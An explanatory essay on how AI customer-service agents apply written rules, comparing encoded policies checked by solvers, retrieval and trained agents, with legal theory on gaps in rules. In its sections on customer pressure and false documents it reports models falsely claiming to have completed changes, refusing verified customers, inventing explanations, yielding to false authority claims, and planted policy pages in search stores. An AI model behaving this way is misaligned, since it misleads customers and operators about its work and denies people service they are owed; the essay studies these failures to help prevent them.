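Governments have long represented written rules formally, a practice called rules as code. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) traces it to New Zealand's Better Rules programme in 2018. France's public finance administration has since used Catala to encode parts of the country's tax law. In 2020 the Australian state of New South Wales translated its community gaming regulation into code, and its consumer agency built a compliance tool with that code. Jurayj and colleagues note that private companies in the United States build similar programs into consumer tax software.

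Some encodings of law have done very well in tests. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) reports that Mlang, a system for French tax law, passed all 476 usable tests that the tax administration's lawyers wrote for 2018. A Catala encoding of family benefits matched the official simulator and exposed a rule that OpenFisca had left out. However, legally trained people who encoded the Australian Copyright Act produced different results unless they first agreed on the meaning of key terms.

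Figures for how much labour such projects take are hard to find. In a rare example, Amazon's researchers spent several hours vetting one airline's refund policy, which is far shorter than a tax code.

Tests like Mlang's need a reliable set of answers from someone other than the encoder. Bae found one in the annual reports of listed South Korean companies, which state whether they qualify as small or medium-sized, a status that brings tax, procurement and financing benefits. Bae encoded the legal definition by hand and compared the results with 10,901 of these statements, covering 1,677 companies from 2015 to 2023. They agreed 89.1 percent of the time, while answering "yes" for every company would have scored about 66 percent. Among companies within 20 percent of the revenue limit, where the rules matter most, agreement was only 76.8 percent.

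Missing rules and facts probably caused more of the disagreements than faulty logic did. In a sample of 60, about a third pointed to ownership rules that Bae had left out, and about a quarter to events before the data began. Some of the companies may also have misjudged their own status. One temporary provision let certain companies keep their old status until March 2018. It appears in the addenda to an amendment, so someone who encoded only the main text would miss it. Adding it, along with a related limit, raised agreement by about five points for 2015 to 2017.

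Bae also had language models write the rules. When Gemini 3.8 Flash received the relevant provisions, its programs agreed with Bae's encoding 98.9 percent of the time but with the companies' statements only 89.0 percent of the time. Comparing a model's encoding only with a manual one can easily miss errors that both share. This limitation also applies to a GPT-4 study that *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) cites, in which evaluators rated 60 percent of the model's encodings as equal to or better than manual ones.

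Trials on American benefit rules show how much people may have to prepare before a model can help. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes experiments run from June 2024 to February 2025 with GPT-4o on food assistance (SNAP) and Medicaid. The model was unreliable at identifying the rules itself, so the researchers wrote a template that listed them, such as the income limit for each family size, and had the model fill in the values. It got none of the income and asset limits right from memory. With passages retrieved from the official manuals, it filled in almost every category perfectly for three states. It got Georgia's certification period wrong because the document collection lacked the relevant text.

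The researchers then asked GPT-4o to write a program that decides whether a food assistance applicant in Georgia has to register for work. They tried three ways of prompting it, and none produced fully correct code. Current models write much better code, but a template like this one still depends on someone knowing in advance which rules to look for.

### When the vocabulary is missing

An and colleagues ran Amazon's system on a 274-page document to test how it handles length. It produced 1,467 rules, 1,968 variables and 600 data types, and these counts grew smoothly with the number of pages. This shows that the system can process a long document, but the researchers measured only the size of the output, not whether the rules were correct or complete. Reading every rule once to check it would take one person about 122 hours, or three working weeks, at five minutes per rule.

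A set of 1,968 variables may still lack the ones a rule needs. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *NEUROSTAR* when they translated 108 sections of Virginia's driving law into temporal logic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first drew up a vocabulary of 352 yes-or-no statements, such as whether a car has stopped. Two language models, each at two settings, then wrote four draft formulas for each section using only that vocabulary. Software looked for sequences of events that some drafts allowed and others forbade, and a language model judged which of these the law allows. The models that wrote the drafts used these judgements to revise them, usually until the drafts agreed.

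For 106 of the resulting formulas, the researchers took one example of conduct the formula forbids and judged whether the law forbids it too. The law did in 89 cases (84 percent). This is a fairly weak test, because a formula can forbid one thing correctly and still leave out most of the section of law.

Saha and colleagues call missing vocabulary the "dominant limitation" they observed. Virginia's section on aggressive driving lists several kinds of conduct, including speeding and following too closely. The system reduced them to a single statement, "the car is driving aggressively", so the formula amounts to "never drive aggressively". It would probably pass the reviewers' test, since aggressive driving does break the law, but it doesn't define what counts as aggressive. The system often dropped distances, speeds and named places in the same way.

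An airline could make the same mistake by encoding "passengers in special circumstances can have a refund" with one variable for special circumstances. The rule would count as encoded, but a language model would still have to decide which circumstances qualify, and it could invent some. The solver would add little, as with the workplace-conduct rules in Policy-as-Logic. Nair and colleagues suggest splitting such judgements into separate calls to the model instead of extracting all the facts at once. This would make the judgements easier to check, though someone would still have to find the criteria in the policy.

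A vocabulary can be adequate for a narrow subject. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) used OpenAI's o1 to encode the rules of CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. They could express all 50 appeal cases without adding new terms, but they had chosen the cases to cover the same five categories, such as income and residency, that they based the vocabulary on. The solver gave the expected verdict about 98 percent of the time when checking official explanations for decisions. This test was also easy, because the researchers created the faulty explanations by reversing the outcome, for example approving an applicant on the grounds that their income was too high.

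Other rules depend on a judgement that no vocabulary can replace. German hospitals need a minimum number of cases to perform certain procedures, and insurers' decisions about these hospitals can depend on whether there are "justified substantial doubts". Bae found that among hospital sites below the threshold, the share entitled to perform a procedure rose from 34 to 64 percent within four years of decisions. An encoder can add a variable for justified doubts, but a person or a model has to decide its value.

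### What share of questions gets an answer

The table collects some results from earlier sections. The last column gives the share of answers that were wrong or, for T-Tech, had any fault.

| Method | Test | Answered or approved | Wrong or faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checker | Questions about long documents | 14.9% of correct drafts | 5.6% |
| Model judge with extended thinking | The same questions | 55.0% of correct drafts | 7.3% |
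| Policy-as-Logic with GPT-OSS | Airline fees | All questions | 0% |
| Policy-as-Logic with GPT-OSS | Income tax | All questions | 69% |
| Hand-encoded statutes with GPT-5 | Invented tax cases | 95% of questions | 9% |
| STARA (retrieval) | Unemployment insurance law | All questions | 8% |
| T-Tech's trained agent | Past customer conversations | 88.9% of conversations | 8.6% |

This table can't be used to rank the methods because only the first two rows use the same questions. The two Policy-as-Logic rows use the same method and model, but their error rates differ by 69 points, so the rulebook and how well it is encoded can matter more than the method.

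The standards for a correct answer also differ. A tax answer had to give the exact amount, whereas guessing would have scored 50 percent on the unemployment insurance questions. T-Tech's judge also counted broken service rules as faults, but an answer with no faults could still miss the customer's point.

In most of these tests, the researchers also assumed that the rulebook was complete. They supplied the rules and asked questions that the rules nearly always covered. T-Tech's conversations came from real customers, who can ask about anything, so its figures are probably the closest to what a company would see.

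### Any text can be indexed

Retrieval has an advantage over encoded policies in representing written rules, because software can index any text, including vague standards and unusual exceptions, without anyone first choosing a vocabulary. A trained agent that reads the documents has the same advantage. But a text index misses company records that aren't text. The files in *τ^τ-Bench*, for example, included hundreds of screenshots and recordings that someone would first have to convert.

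Indexing a rule does not ensure that an agent applies it correctly. When GPT-4o answered questions from Georgia's official food assistance documents, evaluators gave it an average of 4.3 out of 5 for accuracy but only 1.7 for completeness. Asked who was eligible, it listed an "age range of 53-59 years" as the first criterion. That range appears to come from the rules for a work programme, not the general conditions for food assistance. A 30-year-old who believed the answer might not have applied. Digital Government Hub concludes that a model given an authoritative document may still fail to pick out the relevant information.

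A current model would be less likely to make that mistake, but large rulebooks remain difficult. In *τ^τ-Bench*, even the agents built by an expert who knew every rule passed only 41 to 70 percent of conversations when a task covered the bank's whole policy. The lower scores came from tasks with tighter budgets. The expert's agents passed 92 to 100 percent on tasks limited to the bank's business customers.

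These results don't show that encoding would have worked better. Someone would have had to express the same 2,969 facts in logic, and Amazon's 274-page test provides no evidence that a system can do that correctly.

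## How each method fails

A method can cover a whole rulebook and still give wrong answers. Someone may mistranslate a rule or forget to update it, a customer may word a question unexpectedly, or people may give the agent false information. In each case, it matters whether the failure is visible, meaning that software or staff can tell from the output at the time that something is wrong. A program crash is visible, but a fluent answer that quotes last year's policy fails silently, and every customer who asks may get it until somebody complains.

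### A valid proof from the wrong rule

Suppose an airline's policy says that a passenger may claim a bereavement refund within 90 days of travel, and a language model encodes it like this:

```
(= refundAllowed (<= daysSinceBooking 90))
```

The variable should count the days since travel, but this encoding counts the days since booking. A passenger books on January 10, flies on May 20 and claims a refund on June 1. The policy allows the claim because it comes 12 days after travel, but the solver rejects it because it comes 142 days after booking. If the airline's chatbot refuses the claim, a checker that uses this encoding will label the refusal Valid.

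A quick test could easily miss the mistake, because someone who books two weeks before flying and claims a week later gets the right answer either way. Since people book before they travel, the mistake can make the airline refuse valid claims but never pay invalid ones, so nothing unusual appears in the accounts.

An agent that works from the original text can also misread "travel", but if it quotes the sentence, the passenger can see the word.

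Translation can also add rules. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) had language models translate sentences from real confidentiality agreements into logic. One sentence only required either party to return materials on request, but the formal version added permissions and obligations that would survive the agreement. The prompt may have encouraged this by telling the models to write out assumptions that the context supplied. A solver treats such additions as part of the contract, so the translating model has in effect invented a rule before any customer asks a question.

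Even so, the solver was useful. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the text directly, it wrongly found that a claim followed from the contract in 20.3 percent of the examples. Running the solver on its translations cut this to 3.9 percent, but the share of examples in which a valid claim was missed rose from 2.5 to 5.4 percent. The software has to run the solver rather than ask a model to predict its result. When Wang and colleagues asked five models to report what the solver would conclude, at least 15 percent of each model's answers were definite verdicts that the solver didn't support.

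### Translating a rule there and back

Nobody has a correct formal version of a new policy to compare an encoding with. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett proposed a check that doesn't need one in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML. Their method, round-trip verification, has four steps:

1. A language model translates the rule into logic.
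2. In a separate call, the model translates the formula back into English without seeing the original rule.
3. In a third call, it translates that English into logic again.
4. A solver searches for a case in which one formula is true and the other is false. If there is none, the formulas are equivalent and the rule passes.

If a rule fails, a language model identifies the first step that changed the meaning, and the system repeats the process from there, up to three times.

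The researchers tried this on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code. Separately, a small language model compared each original rule with its English back-translation and flagged pairs that seemed unrelated or contradictory.

| Rules | Model | Passed at first (%) | Passed after repair (%) | Flagged among passing rules (%) | Flagged among failing rules (%) |
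|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7 | 85.3 | 9.4 | 13.6 |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3 | 82.7 | 13.7 | 34.6 |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3 | 85.7 | 24.2 | 45.5 |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1 | 78.9 | 20.0 | 37.5 |

The failing rules were flagged more often in all four rows, but each of those groups contained only 11 to 26 rules, so the percentages are rough.

The rise in passing rules overstates how much the formulas improved. An agent would use the formula from the first step, but Claude attributed the failure to that step in only a quarter of its diagnoses on the traffic rules. Repairing a later step leaves the first formula unchanged, so many of the repairs removed a false alarm rather than an error. A small human check also suggests that many failures were false alarms. One of the researchers read 25 formulas without knowing which had passed, and judged 8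 of the 11 failing ones and 13 of the 14 passing ones fully faithful. The other four each had one detail wrong.

A failed check is at least visible, and checks tend to fail on difficult rules. For 26 rules, there was at least one model with which no repair method worked. Many of these rules had exceptions, nested conditions or numerical limits that depended on something else, all of which are common in refund policies.

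The airline's mistake would probably pass this check. The first step writes `daysSinceBooking` where the policy says "travel". The second accurately describes that formula as "within 90 days of booking", and the third turns the description back into the same formula. The solver then confirms that the two formulas are equivalent, because only the first step used the original text and the other two faithfully translated its result. Amrollahi and colleagues give a similar warning about a condition that the first step drops. Amazon's three redundant translations all start from the original text, but they can still share a misreading.

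Comparing the English versions might not help either, because shared words can mislead the small model, and the two sentences about the refund differ by only one word. A person who read them side by side would be much more likely to notice the difference, and wouldn't need to know any logic.

### Checking the translation with a grammar

Two readings are less likely to share an error if they come from different kinds of system. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) uses a hand-written grammar of English, instead of a language model, to derive the possible logical readings of a sentence. A solver then checks whether a language model's formula is equivalent to any of these readings. The method accepts only names that match the words of the sentence, so in principle it would reject "booking" if the sentence used "travel".

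In a test of 2,000 formulas, half of which had one deliberate error, FOL-Proof accepted every correct formula and rejected every faulty one. The best language model judge in the test, a small Qwen model, accepted 98.8 percent of the correct formulas but rejected only 49.9 percent of the faulty ones.

FOL-Proof abstains when it can't analyse a sentence. This failure is visible, but it can leave many questions unanswered. When Clark and Katz required it to approve every sentence in a reasoning problem, all the resulting answers were correct, but it answered only 25.5, 70.2 and 56.7 percent of the questions in three benchmarks. Those benchmarks use short, artificial sentences, and statutes are much harder to parse. The logic also has no arithmetic, so the method couldn't check the 90-day calculation. It also accepts any grammatical reading, including an unintended one. For example, it could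 accept a reading of "A manager must approve every refund" in which one particular manager has to approve them all.

### When customers change the wording

A solver works from facts that a model extracts from the customer's message, so rewording the message affects the solver only if it changes what the model extracts. This is why Policy-as-Logic kept nearly all of its accuracy on reworded airline questions, while plain prompting lost much of its accuracy. But Nair and colleagues found no such advantage on workplace conduct, where the extraction model makes the judgement itself. Rewording there lowered each method's accuracy by one to three percentage points.

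Rewording a question can also change whether an agent searches for the answer. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which the model decides when to search. People rewrote 600 general-knowledge questions, twice each, without changing the meaning. With one 32-billion-parameter model, the rewrites changed the decision to search in up to 55 percent of cases. On questions that combine several facts, spelling errors lowered a similar model's accuracy from 63.4 to 50.6 percent. Customers also make spelling errors, though the ones tested were severe and the models are old. A company can stop wording from affecting the decision to search by requiring a search for every question about its rules, and software can easily detect an answer that has no source.

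Emotional tone seems to matter less. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on the same 132 customer service cases, each with a written policy, and varied only the simulated customer. To complete a case, an agent had to look up the right records, make the right decision and end the conversation as the policy required. Across the 14 models with full transcripts, customers who became frustrated after a refusal lowered the completion rate by only 0.5 percentage points. Agents made wrong decisions in 8.3 percent of conversations with a neutral customer and in 7.7 to 11.5 percent with the eight other customer types.

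The way cases ended changed more. When customers asked for the reason behind a decision, completion fell by 7.5 points, often because the agent passed an already approved case to a manager. In one case, 17 of the 20 models correctly restored a customer's service, then transferred the customer when asked why the problem had occurred. Asked the same question, Gemini 3.8 closed the case as the policy required but invented an explanation that nothing in the case supported.

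### When the rule changes

Suppose the airline used to accept refund claims up to 30 days after travel and now allows 60 days for tickets bought on or after March 1. Each method needs a different kind of update.

| Method | What an update takes | How it handles effective dates | If nobody updates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded policy | Edit the affected rules, then review and test them again | The dates become conditions in the rules | The solver proves the old deadline |
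| Retrieval | Add the new text and record when each version applies | The search selects the version that governs the case | The agent quotes the old deadline accurately |
| Trained agent | Update the documents it reads and test it again; retrain it if it answers from memory | It relies on the dates in its documents | The agent states the old deadline fluently |

All three methods can fail without anyone noticing. For example, a company that corrects a deadline in an encoded policy also has to update the policy's tests, or the corrected policy will fail them. If staff then used AWS's tool for making an encoded policy pass its tests, they could restore the old deadline.

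When a new version of a document is added to an index, the old version will still match the customer's question just as well. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that if a policy changes from "30 days" to "60 days", a search by meaning gives both versions nearly the same score. It also cites *VersionRAG* (2025), in which tracking document versions raised accuracy from 58 to 90 percent.

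Ranking the current version first may not be enough. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested two ways of storing facts that change over time. Both returned the same top result for every question, but one also kept every outdated statement. When the results carried no dates, one model's accuracy differed by 29.5 percentage points between the two stores, and another's differed by 65.6.

Deleting the old version causes a different error. If a passenger bought a ticket on February 20, flew on April 5 and claims a refund on May 20, 45 days after travel, the old 30-day deadline still applies. With only the new text in the index, the agent will promise a refund the passenger isn't owed, and a grounding check will approve the promise. *NitiBench+* (2026), which tests models on Thai law, reports that missing a repealed provision lowered scores about three times as much as reading an amended one. It recommends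 keeping repealed law in the index and having the search software filter by date, rather than relying on the prompt to do so. The airline's software would have to filter by purchase date, which it can take from the booking.

Amendments often arrive as instructions, such as "in section 4, replace 30 with 60", and someone has to produce the combined text. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a study in which language models produced exactly the right text for 50 percent of single amendments and 21 percent of chains of amendments. Some of the other texts may have been only slightly wrong, but even one wrong number creates an invented rule.

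A trained agent that reads the documents before each answer gets the new text immediately, but it may still repeat an old rule it learned in training. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes a way to test for this, which is to find German statutes that changed after a model's training ended and write questions about events after the change, so that a model using the old version answers incorrectly. A company using any of these methods could write one such question for every amendment and ask its agent on the day the amendment takes effect.

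### Customers who press or misstate the facts

Agents often give in to customers who insist, but more on some kinds of question than others. In *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026), simulated users first disputed seven models' answers to exam questions. When the model was right and the user wrong, the two GPT-6 models gave up the correct answer in at most 25 percent of conversations, depending on the kind of pressure. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 96 to 100 percent.

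More forceful wording had little additional effect. Citing a textbook made five of the seven models more likely to give in, although they couldn't check the textbook, and made four of them worse at telling real corrections from false ones. A company can instruct its agent to change an answer only for good evidence, but the agent may then reject valid corrections too. Such an instruction reduced how often Llama yielded to false claims of authority from 97 to 11 percent, but it also reduced how often Llama accepted valid corrections from 99 to 38 percent.

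The same models then worked as support agents. The policy allowed them to change a customer's email address only if a system message confirmed the customer's identity. Five models, including Llama, had 960 conversations each and never made the change without that confirmation, and they acted on at least 98 percent of verified requests. The smallest model, Ministral 3B, broke the rule in 58 of 672 conversations, mostly after the customer claimed some kind of authority. Ministral 8B rarely broke it but refused half of the verified customers and falsely told 20 percent of them that it had made the change.

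Llama's two results are consistent. On the exam questions, it had only its own reasoning to weigh against the user's claim, while the support policy made the decision depend on a message that the customer couldn't write.

A solver takes this separation further. A customer may plead for an exception or cite a regulation that doesn't exist, but the encoded policy has no variable for either, so the solver never receives them. The customer can influence only the facts of the case. Suppose a passenger who flew on January 20 claims a refund on June 1 and says the flight was on May 20. Even with a correct encoding of the 90-day rule, the solver will prove that the passenger is entitled to the refund, because it takes the date as given. Amazon's system returns Impossible when the stated facts contradict the rules, but a lie like this one contradicts only the booking record.

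A customer may also pressure the language model into setting a vague variable, such as "special circumstances", to yes.

A customer can persuade an agent that answers from the policy text to misstate the rule. A grounding check should catch this if it accepts only the policy as evidence of the rule. If it also accepts the conversation, it could approve a false answer because the customer claimed that another agent had said 120 days was fine.

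With every method, the remedy for false facts is to take facts from the company's records where possible. PersonaChatBench suggests that agents do this mainly when the policy requires it. One type of simulated customer doubted something they had said earlier and wanted the agent to check the record. In the 12 cases where customers misremembered a fact and the policy already required a check, the agents met this need in 85.7 percent of scored conversations. In the other cases they met it in 25.7 percent, because they usually accepted the customer's new version. These customers were confused rather than dishonest, but an agent that accepts their corrections without checking will also accept false claims from a customer who is lying.

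### False documents in the searchable store

Anyone who can add text to the collection an agent searches may be able to add a rule. If the search returns a false policy page, the agent can quote it accurately and the answer will pass the grounding check, much as the refund promise did when the search missed an exception. A trained agent that reads the same collection has the same weakness, since it was trained to rely on what it finds.

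*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* cites a 2026 study in which outdated documents caused models to change answers they had previously got right. A deliberately false page could do more harm, because its author can write it to match the questions customers ask.

The obvious defence is to control which documents count as policy. Customer emails, uploaded files and old support conversations may be useful background, but an agent shouldn't treat them as authority for a rule. *ContextNest* (2026) describes a system that returns only documents with published status, and a test that companies could copy. The system's designers wrote outdated versions of six documents, each contradicting the current version on five facts, and asked 30 questions about those facts.

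A false rule can enter an encoded policy only when the policy is encoded or updated, and a reviewer can then ask where the rule came from. If the company re-encodes its documents automatically without review, it loses that protection, and one false document can affect every answer.

### Which failures a company would notice

| Failure | Encoded policy with a solver | Retrieval with a grounding check | Trained agent |
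|---|---|---|---|
| Misread rule | Silent, unless it clashes with another rule | Partly visible, if the answer quotes the rule | Silent, unless it quotes the rule |
| Reworded question | Visible if repeated translations disagree | Visible if the answer has no source | Usually silent |
| Outdated rule | Silent | Visible if the search returns both versions with dates | Silent |
| False facts from a customer | Silent, unless software checks the records | Silent, unless software checks the records | Silent, unless the agent checks the records |
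| False document | Visible if people review each new rule | Silent | Silent, if it reads the document |

Companies can't rely on customers to report what the software misses. One type of customer in PersonaChatBench said "never mind" as soon as the agent refused a request. In the 34 cases where the policy required the agent to escalate, completion fell from 71.6 percent with a neutral customer to 47.7 percent with this one, because the customer often left before the agent notified a manager.

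## Questions the rules do not settle

An agent can have the current policy, a correct encoding and honestly reported facts, and still face a question that the rules don't answer. The right response depends on why the rules don't answer it. The examples below use the simple bereavement rule, which gives the reduced fare to a passenger who asks for it before departure because a parent, grandparent, sibling, spouse or child has died.

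| Why the question is open | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | A passenger whose father has died asks for the fare but doesn't mention when the flight leaves. | The departure time |
| A vague term | The person who died was a foster father who raised the passenger. | A decision about what "parent" covers |
| Silence | The passenger wants to give the reduced-fare ticket to a sister. | A decision by someone who can make new rules |
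| Conflict | A second page, also in force, accepts requests after the flight. | A ranking of the two pages |
| Deliberate discretion | A clause lets staff waive the deadline in "exceptional circumstances". | A decision by staff |

The legal theorists Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin drew some of these distinctions in their 1971 book *Normative Systems*, where they called a missing fact a gap of knowledge and a vague term a gap of recognition, as Navarro (2006) explains in *Lagunas de conocimiento y lagunas de reconocimiento*. Lawyers handle missing facts by using presumptions and vague terms by redefining them. Navarro objects that Alchourrón and Bulygin treated vagueness as ignorance of a term's exact boundary. On that view, both gaps are a lack of knowledge, and there is little reason to separate them.

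An agent still needs to distinguish a missing fact from an unclear rule. A passenger can supply a missing departure time, but no further fact about a foster father will show whether the airline's rule includes him.

Presumptions also need a source. An agent that assumes a passenger asked in time, because most passengers do, applies a presumption the airline may never have adopted. Policy-as-Logic's defaults have the same problem when a customer leaves out a fact.

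*The Gaps in Legal Systems* (Verenich, 2017) describes axiological gaps, where the rules give a clear answer but lack an exception that they morally ought to contain. Suppose a passenger asks for a bereavement discount too late because they were at their dying mother's bedside until after the flight left. The rule requires the full fare. An agent that treated the case as open and granted the discount out of sympathy would be inventing an exception. It should tell the passenger that the full fare applies and offer to pass on a request for special treatment.

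### Open texture

The foster father illustrates what the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart called open texture. *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles or roller skates, which share only some features with cars. Rules of interpretation can reduce the doubt but can't remove it, because they use general words that need interpreting too. Whoever resolves such a case has to make a choice. If the choice rests on relevant similarities and the purpose of the rule, it can be reasonable without being the only correct one.

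Hart thought better drafting could never remove the need for these choices. People who write rules can't foresee every combination of circumstances, and they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. The people who banned vehicles from the park decided that keeping it quiet was worth excluding cars. They made no decision about a child's electric toy car because nobody had thought of one, so an agent wouldn't find the answer by studying their rule more closely.

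The legal theorist Lon Fuller replied to Hart that a rule's language can never determine an outcome by itself, as Schauer (2008) recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. If so, even a case that looks plain depends on something beyond the text, such as the rule's purpose. Hart's view seems closer to everyday customer service, where the weight of a bag or the date of a cancellation usually decides the matter.

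Encoding a policy tends to hide open texture. An encoder who defines "parent" as "mother or father" has excluded foster parents, perhaps without noticing. Hart criticised fixing a word's meaning this way because it settles future cases "in the dark", before anyone knows what they involve. He also accepted that people need rules they can apply without asking an official each time. An encoding can serve both needs if it sorts relatives into covered, not covered and unclear, and sends the unclear cases to staff.

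Rule-makers sometimes leave a rule open on purpose. Hart's examples include laws that require an industry to charge a "fair rate" or provide a "safe system" of work. Individual cases vary too much for the legislature to fix the details, so it lets a specialised body work them out. An airline does something similar when it lets staff waive a deadline in "exceptional circumstances". An agent that makes up its own list of such circumstances takes over a decision it gave to staff. But Hart noted that even these standards have indisputable cases at the extremes. Staff could approve a list of these clear cases for the agent to use and decide the rest themselves.

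### Two unclear clauses in an airline policy

When An and colleagues encoded Ryanair's refund policy, they couldn't tell what happens if a death occurs on the day of travel rather than before it. Suppose a passenger's father dies at six in the morning and the flight leaves at nine that evening. One reading is that the policy excludes this passenger because it provides only for earlier deaths. Another is that nobody considered the case, so the policy doesn't address it. A third relies on the clause's likely purpose, which is to help people whose bereavement disrupts their travel. A death on the day disrupts travel at least as much as one the week before, so the passenger would qualify.

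The other clause offers a refund when a departure is delayed by five hours or more. It doesn't include the condition, found elsewhere in the policy, that the passenger did not travel. A passenger who took the delayed flight could argue that Ryanair would have repeated the condition if it had meant it to apply here. Ryanair could reply that people don't normally get their money back for a flight they took. The clause's opening words, that passengers "may be entitled" to a refund, could mean that Ryanair has discretion or only that other conditions apply.

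These clauses are hard to place in a single row of the table. Whether the policy is silent about a death on the day depends on how the words about earlier deaths are read. Poggi (2022), in *Lacune e interpretazione giuridica in Normative systems*, similarly criticizes Alchourrón and Bulygin, arguing that silence and vagueness are closely related because lawyers must interpret a text before they can identify its gaps. An agent therefore can't always tell what kind of gap it has met. But it can notice that two readings are reasonable, which is enough reason not to present either as the rule.

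An and colleagues concluded that people should resolve such ambiguities while vetting the encoding. If they do, the company should also change the published policy. Otherwise the encoding contains a rule that customers can't find in the authoritative source.

### "Whatever is not forbidden is permitted"

An agent could try to close every gap in the rules with one general principle, either that whatever isn't forbidden is permitted or that whatever isn't permitted is forbidden. Each principle is itself a substantive rule that a company may or may not have adopted, even though both sound like common sense.

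Georg Henrik von Wright, who had himself defined permission as the absence of prohibition, later rejected that view as a serious error. Von Wright, in *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of the 1963 book *Norm and Action*, points out that no authority can list every possible act, since new kinds of act appear as skills and institutions change. There will always be acts that the authority has never considered. This led him to distinguish two kinds of permission:

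- An act is **weakly permitted** if no rule forbids it.
- An act is **strongly permitted** if no rule forbids it and the authority's rules also cover it. Usually this means that the authority considered the act and decided to allow it, but the permission may also follow from its other rules.

If an airline has no rule about transferring tickets, a transfer is weakly permitted. If its policy includes "Passengers can transfer a ticket until the day before departure", a transfer within that time is strongly permitted. Von Wright didn't count weak permissions as rules at all, because a weak permission is only the absence of a prohibition.

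Bulygin (2002), in *El silencio del derecho*, distinguishes weak from strong permission by adding a prohibition and looking for a contradiction. Suppose the airline adds the line "Tickets are not transferable" to its policy. The new line contradicts the existing policy if transfers were strongly permitted, but not if they were only weakly permitted. If they were only weakly permitted, an agent that had promised a transfer would have promised something the airline never granted.

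The principle that whatever isn't forbidden is permitted can be understood in two ways. In Verenich's summary of Alchourrón and Bulygin, the weak version is a tautology, because it means only that acts a system doesn't prohibit are not prohibited in it. The strong version is a rule, found in only some systems, that permits all those acts. Von Wright called a system closed if it contains this rule and open if it has gaps. He also noted that the related principle in criminal law, "no crime without a law", may only limit the authority's right to punish, without giving anyone permission to act. An agent that applies the strong version to an open policy treats every gap in it as permission to act.

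The reverse principle, that whatever isn't permitted is forbidden, has a worse problem, because it can require the impossible. Suppose an airline's policy doesn't mention coats. It permits passengers neither to keep their coats on nor to take them off, so the principle forbids both. Von Wright showed that a narrower version avoids the contradiction by forbidding passengers to *do* anything the rules don't permit, while always allowing them *not* to do it. But someone still has to adopt this version. If the policy didn't mention knitting, an agent that applied this version unasked would tell passengers that they can't knit on board.

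Even if a policy did permit everything it doesn't forbid, it would grant customers less than it seems to. Von Wright separated three levels of strong permission. At the lowest, the authority merely tolerates an act. A permission becomes a right if the authority also prohibits others from preventing the act, and a claim if it orders others to make the act possible. A refund or a ticket transfer is a claim in this sense because the airline has to do something, so the lack of a rule against refunds does not oblige the airline to pay one.

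A company can deliberately make part of its policy exhaustive. If an airline writes "Passengers are entitled only to the refunds listed here", its agent can correctly refuse a refund that isn't on the list. But that sentence wouldn't settle whether a listed refund for bereavement covers a death on the day of travel.

### Does silence mean no?

Navarro (2024), in *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure*, sets out the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's argument that silence never leaves a gap in the law. Raz accepted that vague terms and unresolved conflicts leave some cases open. But he defined an act as "conclusively" permitted when the law provides no conclusive reason against it. The law either provides such a reason or doesn't, so every act is either prohibited or permitted. Raz concluded that when someone claims a service from another person and no law grants a right to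 it, the right doesn't exist and the court should reject the claim.

Bulygin replied that Raz had eliminated gaps by definition. If "permitted" means only "not prohibited", Raz's principle means only that whatever isn't prohibited isn't prohibited. According to Bulygin, this is as informative about gaps as "It is not true that it is raining if and only if it is not raining" is about the weather. Navarro adds that judges may well have a duty to reject claims that no law supports, but that duty would have to come from a legal source, not from the meaning of a word.

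Other theorists defend a version of the principle by looking at what courts do. According to *Mind the (Legal) Gap. Completeness and Closure of Normative Systems*, Ruiz Manero and Bayón argue that a legal system is complete in that its rules for deciding cases are always complete. Even if they are right about courts, their argument doesn't transfer easily to a customer service agent, which can pass a question on instead of deciding it.

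Bulygin and Navarro seem right about the logic, but Raz's example does suggest a statement an agent can properly make to a customer. If an airline's policy has no rule on transfers, the agent can accurately say, "Our policy doesn't give you a right to transfer the ticket." "You can't transfer the ticket" would be inaccurate, because staff may be free to allow it. "You have no right to a transfer" is also unsupported if the agent has read only the airline's policy, because a consumer law might grant that right.

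### What each method does with an open question

A solver that treats unstated things as false can lead an agent to invent a prohibition or a permission. Suppose a Prolog program has one list of permitted acts and another of forbidden acts, and transfers are on neither. If one customer asks whether transfers are permitted and another asks whether they are forbidden, the program returns "no" both times. An agent that relays these results will refuse the first customer and encourage the second. The software can easily prevent this by running both queries every time, because two negative results show that the program has no rule on the subject.

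A solver that can return "undetermined", as Amazon's does, avoids this mistake. But its verdict alone doesn't reveal whether the agent should question the customer or call a colleague. Software could find out by filling in the missing facts in every possible way:

- If every complete set of facts leads to a definite answer, the question is open only because facts are missing. "A death in the family" becomes a clear yes or no once the passenger names the relative.
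- If the claim stays undetermined even with complete facts, the encoded rules don't settle it, and more questions to the customer won't help.

This test works only if the encoding has a variable for the subject. An encoded bereavement policy may have no variable for transfers, and Amazon's checker would then report that it couldn't translate the claim. It would give the same result if the policy does cover transfers but the encoder missed the rule, so someone has to check the policy's text before the agent says that transfers aren't covered there.

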